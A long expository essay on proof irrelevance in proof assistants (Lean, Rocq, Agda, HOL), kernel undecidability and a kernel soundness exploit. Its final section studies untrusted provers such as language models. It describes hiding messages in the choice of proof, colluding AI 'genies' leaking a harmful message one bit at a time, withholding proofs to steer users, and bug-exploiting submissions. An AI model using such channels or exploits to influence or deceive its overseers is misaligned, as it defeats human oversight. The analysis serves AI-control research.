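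Agda first let users mark individual function arguments as irrelevant, and later record fields. Gilbert and colleagues report that in version 2.5.3, this made it possible to squash the type of booleans and then define a function that undoes the squashing. Since all elements of a squashed type are equal, `true` and `false` would have to be equal too, which is the same contradiction as in the `getWitness` example. The Agda developers fixed the rule with the help of the new theory, which treats irrelevance as a property of a type rather than of an individual function argument. Agda's documentation page *Prop* credits the 2019 paper for the design of the resulting universe.

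### Which strict propositions can produce data

A universe of strict propositions is of little use if nothing outside it can depend on a proof. Gilbert and colleagues therefore ask which propositions a user may safely take apart to build data. An obvious answer is "any proposition that provably has at most one element", but it is too generous. For a fixed `a`, consider the type of pairs `(b ; e)`, where `e` proves `a = b`. Up to provable equality it has exactly one element, `(a ; refl)`. Suppose it were a strict proposition and users could still read out the first component. Then, for any `e` proving `a = b`:

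1. `(a ; refl) ≡ (b ; e)`, because both are elements of one strict proposition.
2. Taking first components of both sides gives `a ≡ b`.

So all provably equal terms would become definitionally equal, and type checking would be undecidable. This is also a reason Lean doesn't let users extract the witness from a proof of `∃ x : Nat, x = 3`, even though 3 is the only candidate.

Singleton elimination is too strict in other cases. For example, `≤` on natural numbers can be defined with two constructors. One proves `0 ≤ n` for every `n`, and the other turns a proof of `m ≤ n` into a proof of `m + 1 ≤ n + 1`. This definition fails the singleton test, which allows at most one constructor. Yet the statement alone determines which constructor a proof must use, since the left side is either 0 or a successor, and it also determines `m` and `n`. A proof of `3 ≤ 8` therefore contains no information that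 a program couldn't get from the statement itself.

Rocq's standard library defines `≤` differently. One constructor proves `n ≤ n`, and the other turns a proof of `m ≤ n` into a proof of `m ≤ n + 1`. The two definitions are equivalent, but with Rocq's, `5 ≤ 5` fits both constructors. The second requires a proof of `5 ≤ 4`, which normally doesn't exist. But a checker often works under hypotheses, and contradictory ones could supply such a proof. No algorithm can tell in general whether hypotheses are contradictory, so the checker cannot rule out the second constructor.

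Gilbert and colleagues derive three conditions from such cases. Every constructor argument that cannot be determined from the statement must be a strict proof. No two constructors may prove overlapping statements. Recursive arguments must get smaller in a way the termination checker can verify, which excludes the accessibility proofs that Lean uses for recursion. If a definition meets all three conditions, an algorithm can replace it with a recursive function. For `≤`, the function returns the true proposition for `0 ≤ n`, the false one for `m + 1 ≤ 0`, and `m ≤ n` for `m + 1 ≤ n + 1`.

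One of their examples defines "n divides m" so that it meets the conditions, then gives a function that takes a proof that n divides m and returns the quotient. The function computes the quotient from n and m, and the proof only guarantees that there is no remainder. Unlike the forbidden `getWitness`, the function doesn't need to extract a number from the proof, which compilation erases.

In practice, both systems allow less than the conditions would permit. According to its manual, Rocq allows elimination into data only from empty types such as `False`. In Agda, a function from a type in `Prop` to a type of data can match only the absurd pattern, which covers a case that cannot occur. Agda's documentation therefore recommends defining relations like `≤` as recursive functions from the start, as in the translation above. The restriction affects equality most. Agda users can define an equality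 type in `Prop`, but they can use it only to refute impossible equations such as 0 = 1, because they cannot cast data along it. Rocq's optional Definitional UIP setting restores such casts, but calculation may then run forever.

Lean's developers saw this as a reason to keep their own design. When Massot (2018), in *Proof irrelevance*, asked whether Lean should care about the paper, Gabriel Ebner answered that without subsingleton elimination "you can't even cast along equations". Eight years later, Felicissimo and colleagues largely confirm the complaint, reporting that Rocq users still rely on the old `Prop` for rewriting and recursion, and that Agda users work only with ordinary types. They expect a future release of Rocq to include observational equality, which belongs to the strict universe but allows casts. These casts compare the structure of the two types and don't need to inspect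 the proof.

The universe of proof-irrelevant propositions remains a side feature in both Rocq and Agda. An older Coq manual page, *SProp (proof irrelevant propositions)*, describes a flag that users must set to enable it. The current Rocq manual describes it as on by default but still labels it experimental. Agda requires the option `--prop`.

### Equality proofs with content

Most Agda developments use no special universe of propositions. "There is a prime greater than 5" is then an ordinary type of pairs, and a function can return the first component of a pair. That function returns 11 for `euclid` and 7 for `bertrand`, so the two proofs are provably different. This follows the constructive reading of propositions as types literally, and it is consistent because Agda has no rule making the two pairs equal. Two proofs of the same equation, however, are provably equal by default, because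 Agda's pattern matching lets users prove K. The `--without-K` option turns this off.

Homotopy type theory drops that exception too. Under its central principle, univalence, proofs of `A = B` for types `A` and `B` correspond exactly to equivalences between them. Two types are equivalent, roughly, if there is a function from one to the other with an inverse. Mathematicians routinely treat isomorphic structures as the same, and univalence makes it a theorem that they are equal, so a construction on `A` carries over to `B` by a cast. But two structures can be isomorphic in several ways, and the result of the cast can depend on which isomorphism is used, so a proof of `A = B` has to specify one.

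The smallest example is the type `Bool`, as Chan (2024), in *Internalizing Extensions in Lattices of Type Theories*, explains. `Bool` is equivalent to itself in two ways, by the identity function and by negation, which swaps `true` and `false`. The contradiction with UIP then takes a few lines:

1. Univalence turns the identity into a proof `p` of `Bool = Bool`, and negation into another proof `q`.
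2. Casting `true` along `p` gives `true`, and casting it along `q` gives `false`.
3. If UIP held, `p` and `q` would be equal, and casts along them would give equal results.
4. Therefore `true = false`, which is refutable.

So no consistent system can have univalence and also treat all proofs of the same equation as equal. The same steps refute univalence for Lean's built-in equality, since a cast along any proof of `Bool = Bool` in Lean returns the value unchanged. Agda users choose between univalence and K with a setting. The `--cubical` option makes univalence a theorem, and `--safe` prevents users from combining `--cubical` with K.

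Homotopy type theorists still have irrelevant propositions, but they must prove that a type is one. *Introduction to Univalent Foundations of Mathematics with Agda* (2019) defines a proposition as a type in which any two elements are equal. Proving that a given type meets this definition can be hard, whereas in Lean the user declares the type in `Prop`. If a type has too many elements, homotopy type theorists can squash it, as Rocq's users can, and keep only the fact that it has at least one. They can then state existence with or without a witness, but they must track which version each theorem needs.

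Irrelevance and univalence can also coexist in one system if irrelevance does not apply to equality. Gilbert and colleagues prove that their theory remains consistent with univalence as long as it has no strict equality that can be used to cast data. The conflict arises from equality proofs that affect computation, so a strict proof that 3 ≤ 8, which has no such effect, does not cause it.

### Systems that keep no proof

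The question doesn't arise in the HOL family, which includes HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, because proofs aren't part of the logic's language. The family's design goes back to LCF, a prover that Robin Milner's group built in the 1970s. In these systems a theorem is a value of an abstract data type, usually named `thm`, inside an ordinary programming language. A program can create such a value only by calling the functions that implement the logic's rules of inference, which make up the kernel. For example, one function takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". The function checks the inference step before it returns, so the system can then discard the step.

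The abstract type serves the same purpose as type checking a proof term in Lean. Only the kernel's functions can produce a `thm`, so every `thm` comes from a valid derivation. Deriving "there is a prime greater than 5" by Euclid's argument and by Bertrand's postulate gives two values with the same content: the statement and any hypotheses it depends on. Neither value includes the prime from its proof (11 or 7). Each proof is carried out as a sequence of function calls, which some of these systems can record on request so that another program can recheck it. The logic has no terms for proofs, so no formula can assert that two proofs are equal or different.

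De Bruijn's logarithm causes no difficulty in HOL, where it takes only a number, and theorems about it include "x is positive" as a hypothesis. As a result, log(−1) is also a legal expression, but the useful theorems don't cover its value. PVS, which has a richer type system, lets a user restrict the logarithm to positive numbers and requires a proof of positivity when someone applies it. Werner notes that proofs are still not objects of PVS's formalism, so the finished expression contains only the number. He shows that his own theory, which keeps proofs but ignores them, is closely related to PVS's approach.

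### Irrelevance from classical logic

A classical mathematician working in a system like Rocq gets proof irrelevance even if the system's designer did not build it in. Classical mathematics accepts the principle of excluded middle, which says that every proposition is either true or false. Barbanera and Berardi (1996), in *Proof-irrelevance out of excluded-middle and choice in the calculus of constructions*, proved that this principle and the axiom of choice together imply proof irrelevance in the calculus of constructions, from which Rocq's theory developed.

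Thierry Coquand proved a related result that needs excluded middle alone. It applies to any universe of propositions that is impredicative, meaning that a proposition may quantify over all propositions, itself included. *Notes on axiomatising Hurkens's Paradox* (2015) gives the idea of the proof. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose some proposition `U` has two different proofs, `t` and `f`.
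2. By excluded middle, every proposition `A` is either true or false. Send `A` to `t` if it is true and to `f` if it is false. The result is a proof of `U`, so Rocq allows this use of "or".
3. The original truth value can be recovered: `A` holds exactly when its image equals `t`.
4. `U`, a single proposition, therefore contains a stand-in for every proposition, including `U` itself. A universe that fits inside one of its own members leads to a contradiction, by an argument related to the paradoxes of naive set theory.
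5. So `t` and `f` cannot be different, and by excluded middle they are equal.

Rocq's standard library contains this proof and, as Chan notes, a modern version of Barbanera and Berardi's construction, which needs excluded middle but not the axiom of choice. A Rocq user who assumes excluded middle can prove `euclid = bertrand`, but not by reflexivity, because the equality is not definitional. The result also explains why Rocq restricts elimination from a universe that is not itself proof-irrelevant. If a program could extract the witness from an existence proof, anyone who assumed excluded middle could derive 11 = 7.

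Excluded middle for all of `Prop` also rules out univalence for Rocq's standard equality, since that equality is in `Prop` and would satisfy UIP. Homotopy type theorists who want classical logic assume excluded middle only for types with at most one element. Step 1 then fails, because no such type has two different elements. Conversely, Werner found that in his theory, which has irrelevance built in, the axiom of choice makes equality decidable, which brings the theory close to classical logic.

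The table compares the systems as they come, before a user adds axioms. "Observe" means that some result depends on which proof was given.

| System | Two proofs of one proposition | Is the rule definitional? | What can observe a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, `Prop` | Always equal | Yes | No type or program; tactics can read the term |
| Rocq, `Prop` | In general, neither provably equal nor provably different | No such rule | The kernel, when it compares terms containing proofs; no extracted program |
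| Rocq, `SProp` | Always equal | Yes | No type or program; only empty types give data |
| Agda, `Prop` | Always equal | Yes | No type or program; only the absurd pattern gives data |
| Agda, ordinary types | May differ, but proofs of one equation are provably equal | No | Any function that takes the proof as input |
| Homotopy type theory | May differ, even for equations; equal where someone has proved that the type has at most one element | No | Any function, including casts along equations |
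| HOL4, HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL | Proofs are not terms | The question does not arise | Nothing in the logic; a proof recorder, if switched on |
| PVS | Proofs are not terms | The question does not arise | Nothing in the logic |

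## What does proof irrelevance cost the checker?

Proof irrelevance saves the kernel work when it compares two proofs, but it creates a difficulty when a calculation depends on a proof, as casts and some recursive functions do. Without irrelevance, the form of the proof determines whether such a calculation can continue. Under irrelevance, a calculation that continues with one proof should continue with any other proof of the same proposition, so the kernel has to make that decision without examining the proof. For some propositions, no method of deciding is both always correct and certain to finish.

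### Recursion that need not end

The main difficulty comes from the accessibility proofs that Lean uses to justify recursion. Their only constructor, `intro`, builds a proof that `x` is accessible from proofs that the elements below `x` are accessible. When a function recurses on a proof that starts with `intro`, the kernel can unfold the call, and each recursive call then uses one of the proofs given to `intro`.

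If proofs could differ, the kernel could stop whenever it found no `intro`. Irrelevance takes this stopping rule away. Let `h` be any proof that `x` is accessible, even a bare hypothesis:

1. If `x` is accessible, so is every `y` below it. Applying this lemma to `h` gives a proof for each such `y`.
2. `intro` assembles those proofs into another proof that `x` is accessible. Call it `inv h`.
3. `h` and `inv h` prove the same proposition, so they are definitionally equal.
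4. `f x (inv h)` unfolds because `inv h` starts with `intro`, so `f x h` must also equal the unfolded expression.
5. The same argument applies to every recursive call inside it.

As Felicissimo and colleagues observe, every accessibility proof may as well start with a constructor, so every such recursion can unfold.

This does no harm when the ordering has no endless descent and the argument is a specific number, because the function eventually reaches a case with no recursive call. But the kernel also compares expressions under hypotheses, which can be false. Suppose a theorem assumes that 0 is accessible in the ordering where larger numbers count as lower. The assumption is false, because 0, 1, 2 and so on descend forever, but Lean allows it. For any program M, a user can then define a function that, given n, returns 1 if M stops within n steps and otherwise calls itself on n + 1. The assumption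 makes this recursion legal.

If M stops after a million steps, about a million unfoldings show that the function's value at 0 is definitionally equal to 1. If M never stops, the unfolding never ends and the two are not definitionally equal. A checker that always answered correctly could therefore tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. (The equation is *provable* in both cases, since anything follows from a false assumption, but the kernel doesn't search for such proofs when it compares expressions.)

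In *Type theory of Lean*, Carneiro (2019) announced his master's thesis, which works out these consequences. He proved that definitional equality under Lean's rules is undecidable and that the equality Lean's kernel computes is not transitive. A year earlier, in *unique typing*, Carneiro (2018) reported that under the full rules an expression still has only one type, up to definitional equality. His argument used a method of calculation that always unfolds accessibility recursions, and so never finishes on them. It gives what he calls a semi-decision procedure, which eventually confirms any equality that holds but may run forever on one that doesn't.

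### What the kernel decides instead

Lean's kernel unfolds a recursion on accessibility only when it can find the constructor in the proof it has. In *What is the subject reduction debate?*, a discussion that Rute (2022) opened, Carneiro separates two relations that people call definitional equality. The ideal relation follows the written rules and is transitive and undecidable. The algorithmic relation, which is roughly what Lean implements, holds in fewer cases. Lean's reference manual describes definitional equality as reflexive and symmetric but not transitive.

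Carneiro's example is a function `my_rec` that returns 1 for every input but recurses, formally, on an accessibility proof. For a hypothesis `h`, the kernel gives these answers:

| Comparison | Kernel's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `my_rec x h` and `my_rec x (inv h)` | equal | `h` and `inv h` prove the same proposition |
| `my_rec x (inv h)` and `1` | equal | `inv h` starts with the constructor, so the function unfolds |
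| `my_rec x h` and `1` | not equal | the kernel finds no constructor in `h` |

Jihyeon Kim translated the example to Lean 4 in October 2025 and got the same answers.

A user can prove `my_rec x h = 1` in two steps. First, `rfl` proves `my_rec x (inv h) = 1`. The user then declares that this is also a proof of `my_rec x h = 1`, and the kernel accepts it. The intermediate statement `my_rec x (inv h) = 1` evaluates to `1 = 1`, but if someone writes `1 = 1` in its place, the kernel rejects the proof. Lean therefore lacks subject reduction, the property that evaluating part of an expression leaves the whole expression well typed.

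Two correct checkers can disagree about cases that involve transitivity through accessibility. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* lists test files for these cases with no required verdict. Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, rejects one of them and accepts a variant.

Felicissimo and colleagues add that checking in Lean can also run into an endless calculation, which Lean cuts off after an adjustable number of steps. A small change in how Lean chooses what to unfold can therefore break a proof it used to accept. To make this less likely, Lean now hides proofs of well-foundedness by default, and users who want to calculate with them must explicitly enable it.

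Lean's designers accepted this drawback to get convenient recursion. Carneiro explains in Rute's discussion that Lean's compiler can erase a termination proof because accessibility is a proposition. If accessibility were data, the compiler would need extra machinery to let a runnable program depend on a termination proof that cannot be run. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives a different reason for letting some propositions produce data. His example is a function that combines two lists of the same length element by element. `rfl` proves the expected equation for nonempty lists, and he says it would fail without subsingleton elimination.

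### A proof that calculates forever

A type theory has normalization if calculating any well-typed expression always ends. Abel and Coquand (2020) showed in *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* that casts are enough to destroy this property, even without accessibility.

In Werner's theory, as in Lean, a cast disappears only when the two sides of its equation are definitionally equal. Werner rejected the simpler rule of removing every cast, because it breaks subject reduction under contradictory hypotheses. He conjectured that every calculation in his theory ends.

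Abel and Coquand refute the conjecture with a short construction. Let `⊥` be the proposition "every proposition is true", and let `⊤` be `⊥ → ⊥`, which is trivially true. Assume that any two propositions are equal. Then:

1. Define a function `δ` that proves `⊤`. Its input `z` is a proof of `⊥`, so `z` proves every proposition, including `⊤` itself. Used that way, `z` is a function from `⊥` to `⊥`, and `δ` applies this function to `z`.
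2. Define `ω`, a proof of `⊥`. Given any proposition `A`, the assumption provides a proof that `⊤ = A`, and casting `δ` along it gives a proof of `A`.
3. Calculate `δ ω`. By the definition of `δ`, this means using `ω` as a proof of `⊤` and applying the result to `ω`.
4. Used as a proof of `⊤`, `ω` is `δ` cast from `⊤` to `⊤`. The two sides are identical, so the cast disappears and leaves `δ`.
5. The expression is now `δ ω` again.

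In Rocq's traditional `Prop`, the calculation would stop at step 4, because a cast along an assumed equation does not reduce. Under Werner's rule, the kernel ignores the proof and reduces the cast, so the loop continues. In Lean 3.4.2, `#reduce` runs forever on this term.

Abel and Coquand build another looping term without the absurd assumption that all propositions are equal. It needs only propositional extensionality, one of Lean's standard axioms, which makes any two true propositions equal. The term proves a true proposition and depends on no hypotheses.

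A proof whose evaluation never ends doesn't always stop the kernel from comparing expressions, because the kernel never has to evaluate a proof to compare it with another. Abel and Coquand leave open whether Werner's rule makes type checking undecidable. In Lean, though, a function can compute a number from a proof of `True ∧ True`, because that proposition qualifies for subsingleton elimination. If the proof is built from the looping term, `#reduce` has to evaluate it to get the number, and runs until it reaches its recursion limit.

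The developers of Arend, another proof assistant, gave up the general rule for this reason. According to the release notes, which Rute quotes, proofs in `\Prop` are no longer irrelevant in general, because no implementation could keep both irrelevance and normalization.

### Why the logic stays consistent

A logic is inconsistent if it has a proof of `False` that uses no hypotheses. Neither undecidability nor an endless calculation provides such a proof. The looping proof in Abel and Coquand's first construction assumes that all propositions are equal, which is false, and it shows only that this assumption leads to a contradiction.

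Type theorists often derive consistency from normalization. If every proof computes to a final form, they can show that no final form proves `False`. This argument isn't available for Lean, so Carneiro's thesis proves consistency by interpreting Lean's types as sets. A true proposition becomes a set with one element, so all its proofs are the same object. Definitionally equal expressions also denote the same object, whether or not any algorithm can discover that they do. `False` becomes the empty set, so it has no proof, because a proof would have to be an element of that set.

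This argument assumes ordinary set theory and, for every number n, the existence of n inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes large enough to represent Lean's universes. Carneiro points out in *Lean4Lean* that the argument doesn't directly cover Lean 4, which has richer inductive types than Lean 3 and an extra equality rule for structures.

The kernel's narrower equality also seems safe because a kernel that accepts only some of the equalities the rules allow should accept only some of the valid proofs and no invalid ones. In a 2022 discussion, Arthur Paulino wondered what would happen if "an AI learns how to abuse" any unsoundness. De Moura insisted that the failure of subject reduction caused "no soundness issue", and Rute and Massot agreed.

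### Why many type theorists object anyway

Pierre-Marie Pédrot, who works on Rocq, explains in a passage quoted by Rute that without subject reduction, a well-typed proposition can stop being well typed when someone replaces part of it with something equal. The cause is very hard to find, because the user has to apply the typing rules by hand to see where they fail. Pédrot was writing about Rocq, where certain infinite data types also break subject reduction, and he argues that a system becomes less practical as such failures multiply.

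Mathematicians who use Lean were not persuaded. Massot replied that nobody had shown an example that hadn't been built to cause the problem, and Kevin Buzzard pointed to the amount of hard mathematics people had done in Lean. De Moura noted that users rarely handle accessibility proofs directly, because Lean generates them and provides ordinary equations for reasoning about the function being defined.

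Carneiro's experience is somewhere in between. He calls the problem a hazard he has come near only a handful of times, and says it usually appears as slowness. The kernel may quickly confirm that x equals y and that y equals z, but take far too long to confirm that x equals z. He also doubts that decidability is worth much by itself, because an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish can still take longer than anyone could wait, and the worst-case running time for dependent type theory grows extraordinarily fast.

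Another objection is that type theorists' usual methods for proving a kernel correct don't apply to Lean, because these methods often rely on normalization and subject reduction, which Lean lacks. A set-theoretic model shows that the rules are consistent, but not that a program applies them correctly.

### A proof of `False` from two equal propositions

In 2026 the missing transitivity turned out to make some kernels unsound. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* contains a file that proves `False` with no axioms.

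The file defines three truth values, `a`, `b` and `c`, by recursion on accessibility proofs. Irrelevance lets the kernel confirm that `a` equals `b` and that `b` equals `c`. The kernel does not confirm that `a` equals `c`, because the accessibility proofs in that comparison are for different propositions, one about the number 1 and the other about 0.

Since `b` and `c` are definitionally equal, so are the propositions `a = b` and `a = c`, and the kernel accepts a proof of either as a proof of the other. A cast along a proof of `a = b` disappears because the kernel can confirm that `a` equals `b`, but the cast gets stuck if the kernel has recorded the proof as a proof of `a = c`.

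The rest of the file uses this difference to make the kernel treat the same type both as a proposition and as data:

1. The file declares a type, `Owner h`, for each proof `h` of `a = b`. An element of `Owner h` is a box with a truth value inside.
2. It specifies the universe of `Owner h` indirectly, as `Prop` cast along `h`. The cast disappears, so the kernel accepts `Owner h` as a proposition.
3. It then replaces `h` with a proof of `a = c`. The kernel allows this because the two propositions are equal, but the cast is now stuck, and the universe of `Owner` no longer calculates to `Prop`.
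4. By proof irrelevance, a box containing `true` equals a box containing `false`.
5. Before reading a truth value out of a box, the kernel checks that the box is not a proof. An affected kernel could not reduce the universe to `Prop`, concluded that the box was data, and allowed the reading.
6. Reading the two equal boxes gives `true = false`, and `False` follows.

Lean's restriction on getting data from proofs should have blocked this, as it blocks `getWitness`, but the kernel no longer recognized the box as a proof.

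Nothing here refutes the consistency of the ideal theory, where equality is transitive, so `a` equals `c`, the cast disappears and the box remains a proof. The equalities that the kernel accepted were correct, but it wrongly treated a failed comparison as evidence that two things differ. Accepting fewer equalities is safe as long as the next step requires a comparison to succeed, but here the kernel allowed the data to be read because a comparison failed.

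The repair changes the check in step 5 but does not make equality transitive. The kernel must now reduce the type's universe to an explicit one before it decides whether the type is a proposition. If the reduction gets stuck, the kernel reports an error and rejects the file instead of permitting data to be read.

Of the 18 programs listed in the Arena, 14 reject the file, including the current official Lean kernel, and one crashes. The other three accept it: v4.28.0 of the official kernel, an older version of an independent checker called nanoda, and the program that only parses files.

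Forbidding the reading in step 5 would not have been enough, because Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* uses the same kind of substitution without reading a field out of a box. Its boxes contain types, and proof irrelevance makes a box holding the empty type equal to a box holding a type with one element. The file then uses that element as an element of the empty type, which proves `False` with propositional extensionality as the only axiom. The same repair blocks this exploit, which the Arena credits to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI.

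Another related file, described in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, worked only when two of the kernel's internal identifiers happened to collide. `proj-of-subst-prop` needs no collision and gives the same result in a fresh session, so fixing the kernel's record of earlier comparisons would not have stopped it.

### Proving that a checker is correct

*What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2025) divides the correctness of programs that test definitional equality, also called conversion, into three properties. Positive soundness means that expressions are equal whenever the checker reports that they are. Negative soundness means that they differ whenever it reports that they differ. Termination means that it always gives an answer.

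Only termination requires normalization. For positive soundness, it is enough that equal types have equal parts, a property called injectivity. For example, if the function types `A → B` and `A' → B'` are equal, then `A` must equal `A'` and `B` must equal `B'`. Also, no function type may equal `Nat`. Similar facts about terms give negative soundness. Lennon-Bertrand checked these results in Rocq for two algorithms, but the type theory he used has no universe of irrelevant propositions.

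Lean's kernel cannot have negative soundness for the ideal equality, because it reports that `my_rec x h` and 1 are different when they are equal under that equality. It is therefore risky for any part of the kernel to rely on a finding that two terms are different, as the check in `proj-of-subst-prop` did.

Another advantage of injectivity is that a system may be able to prove it about itself. No consistent system of this kind can prove its own normalization, because normalization implies consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Until recently, though, the main methods for proving injectivity either relied on normalization or could not handle some of Lean's equality rules. *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids both problems. The method describes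 a type by the finite pieces of information that a calculation can reveal about it, so the calculation never has to finish.

Their method extends to a universe with definitional proof irrelevance. They have machine-checked versions of the core argument in Agda, Lean and Rocq, but they do not list that universe among the features of these versions. They expect the method to eventually cover the full theories of Lean and Rocq.

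Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* aims to prove a complete Lean checker correct. Its formal specification includes both proof irrelevance and transitivity, so it describes the ideal equality. Carneiro has verified some representative functions of the checker, and the work has uncovered one soundness bug in Lean's kernel. The largest theoretical gap is inductive types, which define accessibility, equality and the boxes in `proj-of-subst-prop`. Lean4Lean does check such definitions, and it correctly rejects that file, but Carneiro has not yet specified exactly which equalities a valid definition may add.

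Felicissimo and colleagues avoid undecidability by changing the type theory. They describe two versions of a system with irrelevant accessibility proofs. In one, the equation that unfolds a recursive function is only provable, so users have to cite it, and type checking is decidable. In the other, the kernel unfolds the function automatically and may run forever. They prove that both versions are consistent and that any proof in the automatic version translates into a proof of the same statement in the decidable one.

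Their modified Rocq lets a user turn on automatic unfolding while proving a proposition and turn it off afterwards. It never has to carry out the translation, because no later calculation depends on which proof the proposition has. They tested this by running basic arithmetic on an evaluator for System F, a small programming language whose programs always stop. Citing the unfolding equation at every step was orders of magnitude slower than unfolding automatically, and calculating through termination proofs in Rocq's traditional `Prop` did not scale.

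## Why does it rarely matter which valid proof an untrusted prover supplies?

An untrusted prover, such as a stranger on a forum or a language model, usually has many valid proofs of a theorem to choose from. If the prover has aims of its own, it may prefer some of these proofs to others. The following argument concludes that this preference gives it almost no influence over the person who asked for the proof:

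1. The user fixed the statement P, including every definition it depends on, before the prover started.
2. The proof uses only axioms that the user allows.
3. The checker accepts a proof only if it really proves P from those axioms.
4. Outside the proof assistant, the user acts only on the checker's verdict. Nobody reads the proof or feeds it to another program.
5. Inside the proof assistant, replacing one proof of P with another changes no type, no computed value and no later theorem.
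6. Therefore the choice among valid proofs of P makes no difference to the user, and the prover can decide only whether to supply one.

A choice is inert if it makes no difference in this way. Premises 1 to 4 depend on the user's tools and habits, and any of them can fail. Premise 5 is a claim about the logic, and in Lean it follows from proof irrelevance.

### The replacement principle

Let `t` be a term that uses a proof `h` of P, and let `T` be the type of `t`, which may also mention `h`. Write `t[p]` for the result of putting the proof `p` in place of `h`. If `p` and `q` both prove P, then

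`t[p] ≡ t[q]` and `T[p] ≡ T[q]`

The derivation turns `t` into a function of `h`:

`t[p]  ≡  (fun h => t) p  ≡  (fun h => t) q  ≡  t[q]`

The outer steps only apply the function to its argument. The middle step uses proof irrelevance, which makes `p` and `q` definitionally equal, so applying the same function to them gives definitionally equal results. Since `T` is also a term, the same derivation works for it. Because the types are equal, a later file that needs something of type `T[p]` can use `t[q]` without any conversion. If `t` is a proof of a later theorem, it remains a proof of that theorem after `q` replaces `p`.

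Proof irrelevance applies to the ideal equality defined by Lean's rules. The kernel tests a narrower relation, so a later `rfl` may occasionally work with one proof and fail with another. If the kernel is sound, the worst outcome is that it rejects a valid file.

Suppose a library has a theorem `big_prime`, which states that there is a prime greater than 5, and its proof could be either `euclid`, with witness 11, or `bertrand`, with witness 7. Mathlib's function `Nat.find` takes a proof that some natural number has a property and returns the smallest number that has it. The property must be one that a program can test, as "prime and greater than 5" is. `Nat.find` therefore returns 7 for either proof, even though the witness in `euclid` is 11.

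A later theorem might be `Nat.find big_prime = 7`, whose statement contains a proof. If someone rewrites the library to replace Euclid's proof of `big_prime` with Bertrand's, the statement in effect changes from `Nat.find euclid = 7` to `Nat.find bertrand = 7`. By the replacement principle, these propositions are definitionally equal, so any proof of one is a proof of the other.

Now take a program. Given a theorem `primes_unbounded`, which states that for every `n` there is a prime greater than `n`, a user can write

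`def nextPrime (n : Nat) : Nat := Nat.find (primes_unbounded n)`

The compiled program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches a prime greater than `n`. Lean requires a proof that this search ends, and the compiler then erases that proof. For n = 20, Euclid's argument guarantees only that there is a suitable prime no larger than 20! + 1, which is about 2.4 quintillion, while Bertrand's postulate guarantees one no larger than 40. The compiled program is the same with either proof, so it stops at 23 and takes the same time to run.

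### One bit of information

The replacement principle applies to terms and programs in Lean, but not to a person who reads the proof. If a proof has 100 steps at which either of two lemmas would work, the prover can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ valid proofs and use that choice to send the reader a 100-bit message. Variable names and unnecessary steps allow much longer messages.

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2010), considers an extreme version of this problem, in which a genie far more intelligent than any human wants to destroy civilization but can communicate only through a filter. The filter could let through any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof might contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the genie more influence. Christiano's solution is a filter that checks the proof and reports only whether it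 is valid.

All 2¹⁰⁰ proofs now produce the same report. The user sees only "accepted" or "not accepted", so the report carries at most one bit of information, however long the proof is. The prover only partly controls that bit. It can't make a sound checker accept P if P has no proof from the allowed axioms, but if P has a proof, the prover can supply it or withhold it. "Accepted" therefore means that P is provable from those axioms, while "not accepted" could mean that P is unprovable, that the prover failed to find a proof, or that it found one and withheld it.

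The timing of the report can carry information too. A user who can distinguish 1,024 arrival times could receive ten more bits from the delay. Christiano's filter accepts messages only during a fixed period, such as the first ten minutes, and always reports at the end of that period.

The one-bit limit applies to each question separately. Christiano wanted to recover a whole proof without letting the genie choose it, so he proposed asking a long series of questions, each to a new genie. The user first asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. Once a genie succeeds, the user asks whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0, and then does the same for each remaining digit. The filter reports only yes or no each time. If every genie does its best, the user gets the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the genies can find, and no genie has influenced which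 proof that is.

Commenters on the post objected that the genies could coordinate. Each could refuse to confirm any proof except one that contained a harmful message, and the user would then spell out that message one digit at a time. Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Even if each answer gives a prover only one bit of influence, that influence can add up to a thousand bits over a thousand answers.

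Withholding proofs can be a problem even if the user never tries to see one. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* (2022), a proposal for using a dangerous AI as a prover, points out that the AI could decline to prove certain theorems so that its users ask different questions and end up following a plan it prefers. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. One remedy it considers is for the users to decide in advance which question they will ask after each possible answer, but they would already need a good plan to do that.

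### What each premise requires

Fixing the statement means fixing what its symbols mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line file that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then proves `1 + 0 = 0`. Lean's standard tools accept the file and display the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. The kernel has made no mistake, because 1 times 0 is 0, but the prover has changed the question. To prevent this, users need to keep their own copy of the statement and its definitions and compare the submitted theorem with it. *SafeVerify*, a tool for checking Lean submissions, compares a submitted file with a reference specification. (If the user's own copy fails to say what the user meant, this comparison won't reveal it.)

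Lean blocks a less obvious way for a proof to change the statement it proves. A Lean file can declare variables and hypotheses once for several results to share. A definition automatically takes as parameters any of these that its body uses, but a theorem takes only those that its statement refers to. Otherwise, a prover could add a hypothesis to the theorem just by using it in the proof. The textbook for Lean explains that the two differ because how someone proves a statement should not influence the statement.

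The restriction on axioms is necessary because a prover who could add any axiom could assume P. *SafeVerify* also guards against added axioms. One valid proof of P might use the axiom of choice and another might not, and any later theorem that cites P inherits the axioms of whichever proof the library contains. The difference doesn't matter to a user who allows the axiom of choice, but a user who forbids it has to reject the first proof.

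The soundness of the checker is a more demanding requirement when the prover is untrusted. The user learns only whether the proof was accepted, but the checker processes the entire proof, and the prover chooses every part of it. A search program that tries anything the checker might accept can run into bugs that no mathematician would trigger by accident. Such a search might find a file like `proj-of-subst-prop`, which made some kernels accept a proof of `False`. The argument for inertness compares valid proofs with each other, so it doesn't apply to a term that exploits a bug, because that term is not a valid proof.

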